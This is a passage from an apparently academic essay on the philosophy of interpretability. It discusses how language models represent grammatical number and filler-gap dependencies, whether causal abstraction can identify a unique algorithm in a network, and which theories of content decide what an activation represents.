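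Directions from common constructions tended to work on rare ones, but not the reverse. There were two exceptions. Relative clauses are the most common construction, but their directions worked poorly on the others. Directions from other constructions also worked poorly on sentences like "Actually, the boy, the man liked", even though these are rare. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how much these constructions differ grammatically from the rest. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how models learn these dependencies, still counts the findings as evidence for a shared representation to which constructions contribute unequally.

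### Shared features in different languages

A state that represents plural number, not just the English words that go with it, might also represent plural number in French or German. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such states in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, built to support 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of each model and probes for properties such as number, gender and tense in every language that had them. They then listed the 32 autoencoder latents with the most influence on each probe.

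The lists for different languages overlapped by up to half. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every latent that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the probes on Llama fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%. These figures show how probes can read grammar out of the model, but they don't show whether the model uses it.

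A second experiment did alter the model's output. While the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, the researchers picked one latent for each property and fixed it at a multiple of the highest value they had observed. Changing a single latent often turned the past tense into the present or a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. For some properties, however, changing one latent was often not enough.

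They report that they had to tune the values separately for particular properties and languages, and that extreme values sometimes made the model repeat one token endlessly. Some latents that strongly affected the probes seemed to have no comparable effect on what the model wrote. To measure success, they tested the finished translations with the same probes they had used to select the latents.

Futrell and Mahowald cite this study as evidence that language models have abstract representations that generalise across languages. The translation experiment supports this for a few properties in four languages. The overlap between lists is weaker evidence, because it might only reflect how well the same latents suit a linear probe.

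### Words bound to positions

All these experiments treat grammar as a set of features that a sentence either has or lacks, but such a set can't capture word order. Suppose a network encodes "boat" as (2, 1) and "house" as (1, 3), and represents a phrase by adding the vectors of its words. Then "boat house" and "house boat" are both (3, 4), although one is a building and the other is a boat.

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, which he introduced in the 1980s, solve this by giving a vector to each position as well. He calls the words fillers (in a different sense from the fillers of gaps) and their positions roles. Let the first position be (1, 1) and the second be (1, −1). To bind a word to a position, multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the position's vector:

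boat in first position: (2×1, 2×1, 1×1, 1×1) = (2, 2, 1, 1)

house in second position: (1×1, 1×−1, 3×1, 3×−1) = (1, −1, 3, −3)

Adding these gives (3, 1, 4, −2) for "boat house". The same procedure gives (3, −1, 4, 2) for "house boat", so the two now differ. One can also recover the individual words from the result. For "boat house", half the sum of each pair of numbers is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which gives the first word, "boat", as (2, 1).

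Subtracting "boat in first position" from "boat house" and adding "tree in first position" gives "tree house". If "tree" is (0, 2), the result is (1, −1, 5, −1), the same as building "tree house" from scratch. No single number in the list stands for the first word, and the edit changes all four.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ask whether trained networks learn this scheme without being designed to use it. They fit a formula, consisting of vectors for words and positions followed by a linear transformation, to match the network's activations as closely as possible. Then they replace the activations with the formula's output and test whether the network still does its task.

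Their most thorough tests were on GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three grammatical exercises, such as putting a sentence into the passive. The researchers replaced the model's activations for the input in every layer. When the formulas used roles designed for each task, such as "subject noun", accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's. Formulas that ignored order did worse.

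They then edited parts of the representation, as in the "tree house" example. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the answer appropriate to the edited input 90.3% of the time on average. The most interesting edits for agreement came from a task that involved changing sentences from the past tense to the present. In "The spies praised the poet who helped the doctor", "helped" becomes "helps" because "poet" is singular. If an edit moves the relative clause from the poet to the spies, the model should write "The spies who help the doctor praise the poet". The edit specifies only where the words belong, not their number. Edits that moved a relative clause in this way succeeded 95.8% of the time.

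McCoy and colleagues also left out certain pairs of word and position when fitting the formula, such as a particular noun as the subject. On every task except arithmetic, the formula still did much better on these pairs than it could have if each pair had its own unrelated code. The best guess for an input with three unfamiliar pairs would then be right one time in six.

Some of their other results fit less well with realism about grammar. In seven language models, including GPT-OSS, they studied the activation at the full stop after a sentence. Positions counted from the left and right approximated this activation much better than grammatical roles did. The researchers had trained a separate network to read these activations, so this part doesn't show what the language models use. The sentences in the grammatical exercises came from a small artificial grammar, and the researchers chose the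 roles themselves. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are only approximately symbolic, since a true symbol system would have followed every edit.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

A change in activations can produce the expected output in a way that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda made this objection in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x and passes it to three hidden units, whose values are

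(x, 0, x)

The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The second unit is always 0 and the third always equals x, so the output always equals x. The first unit also varies with x, but it doesn't affect the output. The second unit is dormant, because it never changes but would affect the output if it did.

Now swap the coordinate along a direction that lies halfway between the first and second units. For an input of 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for −1 they are (−1, 0, −1). Copying the coordinate from the second run into the first subtracts 1 from each of the first two units:

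(0, −1, 1)

The output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as if the input had been −1. The direction carries information about x through a unit that the rest of the network doesn't use, and changing it affects the output through another unit that is normally inactive. An experimenter would naturally but wrongly conclude that the network stores x along this direction and uses it.

In 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop the method that Boguraev and colleagues use, replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it would also count explanations that seem perfectly good. They attributed the illusions reported in real models to the way Makelov and his co-authors had trained and tested their directions. A direction can be genuine even if later layers use only part of it. Suppose two units both hold the subject's number and later layers use only the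 first. The activations vary along a direction split equally between the two units, so half of that direction has no effect on the output. But swapping in another input's value along this direction gives exactly the activation that input would have produced, and it changes the output through a unit that normally affects it.

In the toy network, by contrast, the swap created (0, −1, 1), an activation that no input produces, even though the swapped coordinate came from a real input. So Geiger and colleagues' restriction to reachable values has to apply to the whole activation, not only to the direction that an experimenter is changing.

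This problem affects the studies of grammar differently. A unit that is always zero doesn't help a probe predict anything, so Hao and Linzen's directions are less likely to run through a dormant pathway. Their weakness is the strength of the alteration, since α = 5 sends every coordinate to −4 times its original value, which real sentences may never produce. The weaker settings changed accuracy in the same direction but by less, so the reversal is better supported than the figure of 84.6%. Even erasing a feature can take a network outside its normal range. For example, if singular subjects always give a coordinate of −3 and plural subjects 3, erasing the feature sets the coordinate to 0, a value that no sentence produces.

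Boguraev and colleagues' directions are more vulnerable to this problem, because they were fitted to change the output by any pathway that works. However, a direction like the one in the toy network would transfer to a new construction only if its unread part also distinguished sentences with fillers from sentences without them. Transfer therefore shows that the constructions share something inside the model, but not that the model normally uses it.

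Brinkmann and colleagues deliberately set latents beyond their observed range, and the endless repetitions suggest that this sometimes broke the model. Breakage is less likely to explain the cases where the translation stayed fluent and only the tense changed. The edits to GPT-OSS are easier to defend, because McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to the model's activations rather than to the effects of the edits. Each edit is also meant to produce the activation that a different, real input would produce, so one could compare the two directly.

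### What the content predicted

Even if every intervention worked through the model's normal pathways, an error theorist could accept all of these results. Each result shows that a certain change to the activations makes certain words more or less probable. The experimenters named the directions "plural" and "filler", but the arithmetic would be the same under any other names.

The realist can answer that the names let the experimenters predict something they couldn't have predicted from the numbers. A direction that Boguraev and colleagues learned from questions is a list of a few thousand numbers, and nothing in the list suggests that it will also work on clefts but not on agreement. Running the model on each sentence would show this, but that would be doing the experiment rather than predicting its result. The experimenters based their prediction on the work of linguists, who had grouped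 questions and clefts together long before language models existed, on the grounds that both have a filler and a gap.

Elazar and colleagues give this answer almost no support, since they predicted only that removing a useful property would harm the model's performance. Hao and Linzen give it a little. They tested new sentences, but these had the same form as the sentences used to find the directions, and they looked for an effect of number only on the choice between "is" and "are". If the directions carry the subject's number, they should also affect words like "themselves", but nobody checked this. Directions that only pass information to the verb would explain the results equally well.

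Brinkmann and colleagues come closer, because French and German mark the plural with different words and endings from English. But they chose latents that already mattered in several languages and then tuned the values, so part of their success came from the method. Boguraev and colleagues made a real prediction about untested constructions, controlled for the words being predicted, and were right. But the same content would also lead us to expect that animacy wouldn't matter and that transfer would survive a clause boundary, and those predictions did badly. A realist can narrow the content to fit the results, for example to "a person is waiting for a gap in this clause", but each such change makes the content more like a summary of them.

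The moved relative clause is the best case so far. The grammatical description predicted a change in a verb that the edit did not target, and the prediction was correct about 19 times in 20. This was one experiment in one model, and nobody seems to have repeated it independently.

An error theorist can still say that a relay which responds to fillers in any construction would transfer in the same way. We would then make the prediction from knowing what switches the relay on, and "a filler" would describe the cause of the relay's state, not its content. The two descriptions can be distinguished only when the state occurs without its usual cause, as it did in these experiments because researchers induced it. BERT also preferred the wrong verb in 8.3% of Hao and Linzen's sentences before they altered anything. They don't report whether its activations in those sentences already had the wrong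 grammatical number.

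## Whether one network fits many algorithms

Each of the grammar experiments started from one description of what a model might be doing, and the results of the interventions roughly fit it. This supports the description only if other descriptions would have fit less well. If researchers can find every algorithm in every network, then finding one that stores whether the subject is singular or plural explains nothing.

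### Rocks and walls

Philosophers raised this problem long before language models existed. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every program of a certain simple kind, and John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor. Putnam's argument assumes little more than that a rock is never in exactly the same state twice. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, while a rock that is slowly warming up passes through states r1, r2, r3 and r4. If "A" means "r1 or r3" and "B" means "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just like the program.

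David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping like this matches only what the program actually did. A program also determines what would have happened from a different state or with a different input, and the rock's four states don't. Chalmers also required each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the system, with the same causal relations between the parts.

Causal abstraction meets these demands because it requires interventions on the network to match interventions on the algorithm. But Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel have shown that meeting them isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues call this result an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, since Chalmers's reply doesn't defeat it.

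### Two rules for one verb

A small invented network shows how two algorithms can both fit the same network. After a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet", one layer holds two numbers, (s, n). The value of s is 1 if the subject ("keys") is plural and −1 if it is singular, and n encodes the same information about the attractor ("cabinet"). Later layers read only s, and the network outputs "are" if s is positive and "is" if it is negative. The obvious algorithm stores whether the subject is singular or plural and picks the matching verb.

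A more perverse algorithm stores m, which is 1 if the two nouns have the same number and −1 if they don't. It then makes the verb agree with the attractor if m is 1, and disagree with it if m is −1. This always gives the right verb too. To find this algorithm in the network, an experimenter can use an alignment map that leaves s alone when n is positive and reverses its sign when n is negative. For the four activations that occur, this gives

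(s, n) → (s × n, n)

and s × n is m.

"The keys to the cabinet" has the activation (1, −1), which the map turns into (−1, −1), so m is −1. "The key to the cabinet" has the activation (−1, −1), which becomes (1, −1), so m is 1. Copying this m into the run on "The keys to the cabinet" gives (1, −1), which the map turns back into the activation (−1, −1), and the network outputs "is". The perverse algorithm also outputs "is", because it makes the verb agree with "cabinet" when m is 1. The network and the algorithm give the same output in all 16 cases, in which m is copied from any of the four kinds of phrase into any of the four.

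A realist who favours the obvious algorithm will say that after the swap the activation misrepresents the subject as singular, while one who favours the perverse algorithm will say that it misrepresents the two nouns as matching. Harding's requirement that an intervention leave all other information intact doesn't help to choose between the algorithms, because the map determines what counts as other information. For example, making the attractor plural in (1, −1) and changing nothing else gives (1, 1) if the other variable is s, but (−1, 1) if it is m.

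### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this situation is general. For any algorithm and any network that meet the five assumptions below, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention, or swap, has the same effect on the network's answer as on the algorithm's.

| Assumption | Reason to accept it |
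|---|---|
| One could list all the possible inputs one by one. | Texts are finite strings of tokens. |
| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. | Transformers, the usual design for language models, have this property with probability 1 when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding. |
| From every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer. | This can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. |
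| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer. | Current networks are very large compared with the algorithms that researchers propose. |
| The network gives the right answers. | Otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm before anyone intervened. |

The proof begins by giving each activation new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the activation. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs on the list. Each coordinate works like a catalogue number for the input sentence. One can find the value of any variable in the algorithm from a single coordinate by looking up the sentence and working out what the algorithm would have computed for it.

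Suppose an experimenter copies one coordinate from sentence 17 into the run on sentence 5. The coordinates might then be (17, 5, 5), a combination that no sentence produces by itself. The map has to turn this combination back into an activation, and nothing yet determines which one, so the proof picks an activation from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Small enough changes to it leave the answer the same, so infinitely many activations would work, and each new combination can have its own.

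The map therefore already contains the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only a distinct label for each input and some way of producing each answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn the map from examples.

The theorem depends heavily on its second assumption, that language models throw away almost no information. A network that does throw information away rules out some algorithms. In Geiger and colleagues' equality network, for example, the first hidden layer has the same values whether the first two inputs are both 0 or both 1. An algorithm that stores the first input at that point cannot fit under any map, because the layer no longer contains that input. If the assumption holds for language models, they rule out very few algorithms.

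### Perfect scores without training

To find out whether the problem arises in practice, Sutter and colleagues searched for alignment maps and measured their interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer ÷ all swaps tested

The search method, distributed alignment search, fixes how many coordinates each variable gets, then trains the map until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The experiments tested the result on swaps not used in training. They compared individual neurons, linear maps that rotate or reflect the activation space, and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks.

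For one task, Sutter and colleagues used Geiger and colleagues' same-or-different comparison of two pairs, but made each item a list of four numbers. They trained a network with three hidden layers to do this almost perfectly. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones, which could have suggested that the network had finished with the two comparisons by then. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights that had not learned the task.

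Sutter and colleagues also studied sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. They looked for it in Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the larger two learned the task, but the algorithm scored 100% with non-linear maps on randomly initialised models of every size. It fitted the two smallest models less well after training than before. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models bunch together late in training, which makes the information in them harder to reach.

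The theorem doesn't cover these results, because a random network doesn't meet its fifth assumption. Training used a million swaps and adjusted the map by comparing the network's answers with the algorithm's. A powerful enough map can therefore learn to do the task itself, with the network only outputting the answers. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did without swaps.

In practice, however, researchers can't find every algorithm in every network. Sutter and colleagues tried a third algorithm for the comparison task, which copies the first item and leaves all the comparing to the last step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 swaps fitted them with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million swaps, accuracy never exceeded 55%, even on the training swaps. A perfect map may well exist, but the researchers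 did not find one.

According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can also align with different subspaces of the network's activations. So people who agree that a model stores the subject's number could still disagree about which part of an activation is the vehicle.

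### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply is to forbid the maps that cause the trouble. In the invented network, this works. Suppose the experimenter may only swap the coordinate along a single direction, at an angle θ to the s axis. Copying from "The keys to the cabinets", (1, 1), into "The keys to the cabinet", (1, −1), changes s to

1 + sin 2θ

This is never negative, so the network never gives the answer "is", which the perverse algorithm requires. No direction gives the perverse algorithm's answer in more than 10 of the 16 swaps. The s axis gives the obvious algorithm's answer in all 16.

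Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test on networks whose algorithm they knew. Let P, Q and R each represent whether two items are the same. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". One algorithm stores the values of "P and Q" and "Q and R", while the other stores Q and "P or R". The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in particular units of its second layer and another to hold the second algorithm's.

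| Network trained to use | Map | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | Linear | Perfect | About 75% |
| First algorithm | Non-linear | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Second algorithm | Linear | About 65% | Perfect |
| Second algorithm | Non-linear | Perfect | Perfect |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps did not distinguish between the algorithms. This is good evidence for allowing only linear maps, but the test favoured them because the researchers had forced these networks to store each variable in its own units, which is the easiest case for a linear map. When they let a network learn the same task in the usual way, the first algorithm's score with linear maps rose in the last two layers and later fell, while its score with non-linear maps stayed near perfect. They hypothesise that the network first stored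 these variables linearly and then changed to a non-linear code. If so, someone who used only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network had stopped using the algorithm.

The restriction therefore depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, such as lines and planes. There is some reason to expect this, since a layer multiplies activations by tables of weights, which makes it easy to read a value that varies along a line. But layers also perform nonlinear operations, so the expectation could be wrong. A linear search can't test the hypothesis, because a failed search could mean either that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that it stores the variables in some other way.

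Several findings count against the hypothesis, though some are less damaging than they look. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they arrange numbers along a helix. A circle needs a plane rather than a line, so these results refute the idea that every feature has a single direction. They are still compatible with a linear search that allows several coordinates per variable.

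Csordás and colleagues found a more serious exception in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. Geiger and colleagues explain that in these networks, a vector's direction stores the symbol and its size stores the symbol's position. If the first symbol has size 1 and the second has size 0.1, the sequence "A A" adds up to 1.1 along the direction for A. No line or plane holds the first symbol by itself, and swapping the coordinate along A's direction changes both symbols.

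Sutter and colleagues cite a 2021 study by White and colleagues in which a non-linear version of the structural probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than the linear version did. Geiger and colleagues, however, know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. This is only mildly reassuring, because almost none of the searches they list could have found one.

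### Simpler maps, untrained networks and new inputs

One could allow non-linear maps but count their complexity against them. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a non-linear map with eight layers worked almost perfectly both before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only at the end. The linear maps' score roughly followed the model's own performance, which began to improve around training step 3,000. Training evidently made the algorithm much easier to find.

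Researchers have no agreed way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. If a linear map scores 90% for one algorithm and a two-layer map scores 98% for another, they have no shared standard for deciding which algorithm the network uses. They had the same argument about probes and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never settled it.

Comparing trained with untrained networks is easier and, as with sparse autoencoders, would catch the worst mistakes. However, researchers cannot use this comparison to choose between two algorithms if both fit the trained network better than the untrained one. This might be true of the obvious and perverse algorithms for agreement.

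Testing on new inputs gave the clearest result in favour of realism. In their main experiments with names, Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new sentences, but the same names could appear in training and testing. When they tested on names that were not in the training data, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. Presumably, the map for the random model had learned about particular names, while the map for the trained model had captured something that the model does with any name. This was a single comparison, with one algorithm and one layer.

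Testing on new inputs doesn't eliminate every rival, though. The experiments with P, Q and R used lists of random numbers, so the test inputs were also new, and non-linear maps still gave the wrong algorithm near-perfect scores. The perverse rule for agreement will also work for any nouns, because its map needs only the two grammatical numbers.

A better test uses a different kind of sentence, such as "The keys are", which has no attractor. The perverse algorithm then has no value for m and no noun to compare the verb with, while the obvious algorithm works as before. One could add a clause to the perverse algorithm for sentences with one noun, and another for sentences with three, but each would be added to handle a case that the obvious algorithm had already predicted.

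### What non-uniqueness supports

An error theorist could use the theorem to argue that statements about what an activation represents are false. Saying that an activation represents a plural subject presupposes that the network runs an algorithm with a variable for the subject's number, rather than some other algorithm. But every algorithm fits the network, so there is no fact about which one it runs, and the presupposition fails.

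The weak step in the argument is the inference from "every algorithm fits" to "there is no fact about which one the network runs". The theorem shows that maps exist, but not that they predict equally well what the network will do with other names or constructions. The argument would also undermine the error theorist's own account. If we cannot say whether a state represents a plural subject or a mismatch between two nouns, we also cannot say which of the two it is a relay for. An error theorist who explains agreement by relays therefore needs restrictions on maps as much as a realist does, and only someone who describes just the weights and the arithmetic can do without them.

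Realists also have to give something up. Geiger and colleagues accept that networks implement all these algorithms in a minimal sense, and they regard the proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm one chooses. They had also suggested that an activation inherits its content from the variable it corresponds to. Together, these claims would give the activation at "keys" far too many contents. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this risk and mention an independent account of content as one way to narrow the choice.

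Shea's theory could do this for the invented network. Its later layers read only s, and training would have preserved those weights because s correlates with whether the subject is singular or plural. In contrast, m appears only after an experimenter applies a map. In a real model, later layers read an activation in many ways at once, so it would be much harder to say which variable training had favoured.

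These results fit better with the views of deflationists such as Egan. Geiger and colleagues think that the right class of maps may depend on the kind of system, the task and what researchers want to explain. If so, the question of whether a network "really" uses one algorithm rather than another may sometimes have no answer independent of researchers' purposes. But those purposes don't determine whether a map fitted to one set of names will work on another. Where two algorithms lead to different predictions about new cases, the network's behaviour can be evidence against one of them, whatever the researcher wanted to know.

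Non-uniqueness is therefore a better argument for stricter methods than for an error theory. Researchers should choose the class of maps before they search, run the same search on an untrained network, and test rival algorithms on words and constructions not used in the fitting. The theorem is less of a problem for the main experiments on grammar because they used linear directions. Boguraev and colleagues used a single direction and then tested it on a construction they had left out, so the map itself could contribute very little to the result.

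## Whether the content is grammar, text statistics or the next word

Even if researchers have ruled out the rival algorithms and agree that a model uses one direction, d, to choose between "is" and "are", they could still disagree about what a high value along d means. It could mean that the subject is plural, that an earlier noun ended in -s, or that a plural verb is likely to come next. All three are true after "The keys to the cabinet" and many other plural subjects in English, so a probe fitted to ordinary sentences could find the same direction whichever interpretation is correct. But the interpretations differ about when the activation is false, so a realist who blames an incorrect verb on misrepresentation has to rule out at least some of them.

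### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this kind of difficulty its best-known form in the 1980s. Suppose a mental state represents whatever reliably causes it. Horses cause thoughts of horses, but so do some cows on dark nights, so the thought would mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and someone who took such a cow for a horse would not be mistaken. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the content becomes an "or" that includes whatever causes the apparent errors. The frog's "fly or bee" is another example.

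Fodor's own solution was that one cause depends on the other. Cows cause horse thoughts only because horses do, but horses would cause them even if cows never did, so the content is "horse". It is unclear how this would work for d. Perhaps misleading nouns activate d only because plural subjects do. But a network might first learn to respond to any recent noun ending in -s and only later restrict the response to subjects. The response to subjects would then depend on the response to endings.

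Other philosophers appealed to biological function. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, dates this approach to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s. Shea's theory also takes this approach. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies it to the frog, which snaps at any small black flying thing. Frogs kept this disposition because such things were usually flies, or nutritious, so a frog that catches something else has failed.

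This removes the disjunction, but "flies, or nutritious" still leaves open which of the two is the content. Fodor objected that natural selection cannot settle this. If flies, food and small dark specks were nearly always the same objects where frogs evolved, then whatever favoured snapping at one favoured snapping at all of them.

The artificial English that Ahuja and colleagues used creates the same situation in a network, since whenever training rewarded a network for following the subject, it also rewarded it for following the nearest noun. A theory that bases content only on what training rewarded would leave the content undecided, even though the networks' behaviour on new sentences could favour one answer. Ordinary text is less ambiguous because it contains sentences like "The key to the cabinets is", which penalise a network for following the nearest noun.

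### What the later layers need

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau discusses monkeys that respond to a leopard alarm by running up trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up and to a snake alarm by looking down. He holds that the listeners' responses fix what a call means, and that a call is true when the response it prompts would be appropriate to the monkeys' survival.

In a language model, the listeners are the later layers, which respond to a high value along d by raising the score of "are". In training to predict text, this response is appropriate when the next word is a plural verb, so Papineau's analysis seems to favour the next-word reading. The earlier argument from Shea's theory excluded the content "plural subject or misleading singular subject", but it doesn't exclude the next-word reading, because plural subjects affect training only through the words writers put after them.

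The two readings differ on what counts as an error because writers make mistakes. Suppose that 10% of writers who get as far as "The key to the cabinets" continue with "are" and 90% with "is". A model that gives "are" a probability of 10% has an expected loss of 0.47 bits. A model that gives it 1% has an expected loss of 0.68 bits, so training would favour the first model. A small shift towards "plural" after this phrase would then make the representation more accurate on the next-word reading, but move it towards error on the subject reading.

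The subject reading does better if d also controls "they" and "themselves", because the responses then no longer have a plural verb in common.

### Prediction, facts and human opinion

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for contents about the world, such as which city is the capital of Poland. Williams considers theories on which a state represents something by sharing its structure, as a map does. Like Shea, he requires the system to exploit the match, which means that the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal structure and its success must depend on how well that structure matches the thing represented.

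Experiments by Merullo and colleagues, cited by Williams, provide some evidence of the required sensitivity. The researchers extracted the vector that a model added to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the activation for "China" could produce "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

It is harder to establish whether success depends on the match, because one first has to know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that most people haven't heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. He thinks training history determines the task. Pre-training, the initial training on text, rewards probable words whether or not they are true. Fine-tuning with human feedback rewards answers partly because they are true.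 A model with only pre-training might still use geography to make predictions. For example, it could imitate someone who is bad at geography by starting from the real capital and then changing the answer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more ambitious case in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They think a model's state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. The information can come from other people's words, as most people's information about enriched uranium does. Predicting tokens is only a model's immediate function, and doing it well can serve further functions that depend on how the world is. Their main argument is that fine-tuning for factual accuracy preserves states that help the model give true answers.

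They argue more tentatively that pre-training can be enough in limited domains. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a network with limited capacity can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT. A similar argument supports the subject reading, because English has countless phrases that call for "are", "have" and "they", and one property, having a plural subject, accounts for most of them.

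Their theory implies that content makes no difference to what a model does at a given moment, which an error theorist will welcome. They imagine an untrained model that happens to have the same parameters as a trained one. It would give the same outputs, but they accept that its states would represent nothing, because no training selected them. A realist can answer that content is meant to explain why the trained model's answers tend to be right, not what the model does at a given moment. The duplicate's answers would also tend to be right, but only by accident.

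*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) uses the same kind of theory to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the activations of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly objects that a model's training connects it to the world through human raters, whereas evolution selected animals for success at feeding and fleeing. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that if models have implicit beliefs, these are about correlations between tokens in their training data.

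In the case of grammar, the value along d can't stand for the text statistics themselves, because it changes from sentence to sentence, but how often "are" follows "keys" in the training text stays the same. If those statistics are anywhere in the model, they would have to be in the weights. At most, the value could mean that the current sentence is of a kind that plural verbs usually follow, which is the next-word reading.

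### Models of a corpus

*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2022) proposes calling neural language models "corpus models", a name that Veres argues better reflects where the networks come from and what they contain. He points out that the networks also write working programs, and that rules like those of traditional grammar define the syntax of programming languages. The networks' success with a language is therefore no evidence that it lacks such rules, although some people take it as a sign that natural language doesn't need them.

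Veres writes about whole networks rather than directions, but his view bears on how to interpret d. A perfect model of a corpus would reproduce its writers' agreement errors as often as they occur, so it would not need a stricter standard of grammar.

Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, thinks language models can serve as scientific models of a public language, which belongs to a community rather than to any one speaker's mind. He rejects the view that they model only their training data. Chomsky has dismissed public languages as arbitrary because the boundary between German and Dutch, for example, is as much political as linguistic. Grindrod replies that economists study wages in the North of England without an exact border for the region. The results on rare words lend him some support, because a model that follows grammatical rules even with nouns that are rare in its training data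 has learned more than a list of what those data contain.

If English is a set of conventions in a community, the objection that models only learn what people think is weaker for grammar than for geography. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that people can alter training text and feedback, so nothing guarantees that what a model learns will keep matching the world. If everyone wrote that Kraków was the capital of Poland while the government stayed in Warsaw, a model trained on this text would be wrong. But "the keys is" would be correct English if everyone wrote it. An individual writer's slip is still a mistake because it departs from the community's usage.

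### "The key to the cabinets are"

Suppose a model prefers "are" after "The key to the cabinets", and its activation has a high value along d. On the subject reading, the activation is false because the subject, "key", is singular. On the suffix reading, it is true because "cabinets" ends in -s. The mistake then arises when later layers use this to choose the verb. On the next-word reading, the activation is false if most writers would continue with "is".

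Repairing the error, as Giulianelli and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish these cases. If d registered the ending of "cabinets", lowering the value would also make the model predict "is".

A single error can't settle what d represents, so the overall pattern of errors is more useful. Suppose, in an invented example, that d has a high value in 80 of 1,000 sentences that have a singular subject and a misleading noun in -s. If d represents a plural subject, it is wrong in those 80 sentences, whereas if it represents the -s ending, it is wrong in the other 920. A detector that missed most endings would be a poor one, and training would be unlikely to preserve it for that purpose.

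The answer can depend on which sentences one counts. The recurrent network that Linzen and colleagues tested in 2016 scored well below chance on sentences with four attractors, so in those sentences a state that controlled the verb would have matched the attractors more often than the subject. Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, and a function-based theory assigns content by what made the state useful over the whole of training. It could still support the view that the state represents the subject's number.

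### Sentences that separate the readings

One can also choose openings on which the readings disagree:

| Opening | The sentence's subject is plural | An earlier noun ended in -s | A plural verb is likely next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The key to the cabinets | No | Yes | No |
| The children near the door | Yes | No | Yes |
| The keys that the man | Yes | Yes | No |

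Irregular plurals like "children" help test the suffix reading, but rare nouns don't, because most of them also form their plural with -s. The last opening distinguishes the subject reading from the next-word reading, since it might continue "holds are on the table". If d carries the number of the sentence's subject, lowering it at "man" should leave "holds" unchanged and later turn "are" into "is". If d carries a prediction about the next verb, raising it at "man" should turn "holds" into "hold".

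Hao and Linzen came close to testing this with "The author that the teachers admire is happy". The activation at "author" affected the choice of "is", even though the next verb after "author" is "admire". However, "is" was the word that BERT had to fill in, so the activation could still have been about that verb rather than the subject.

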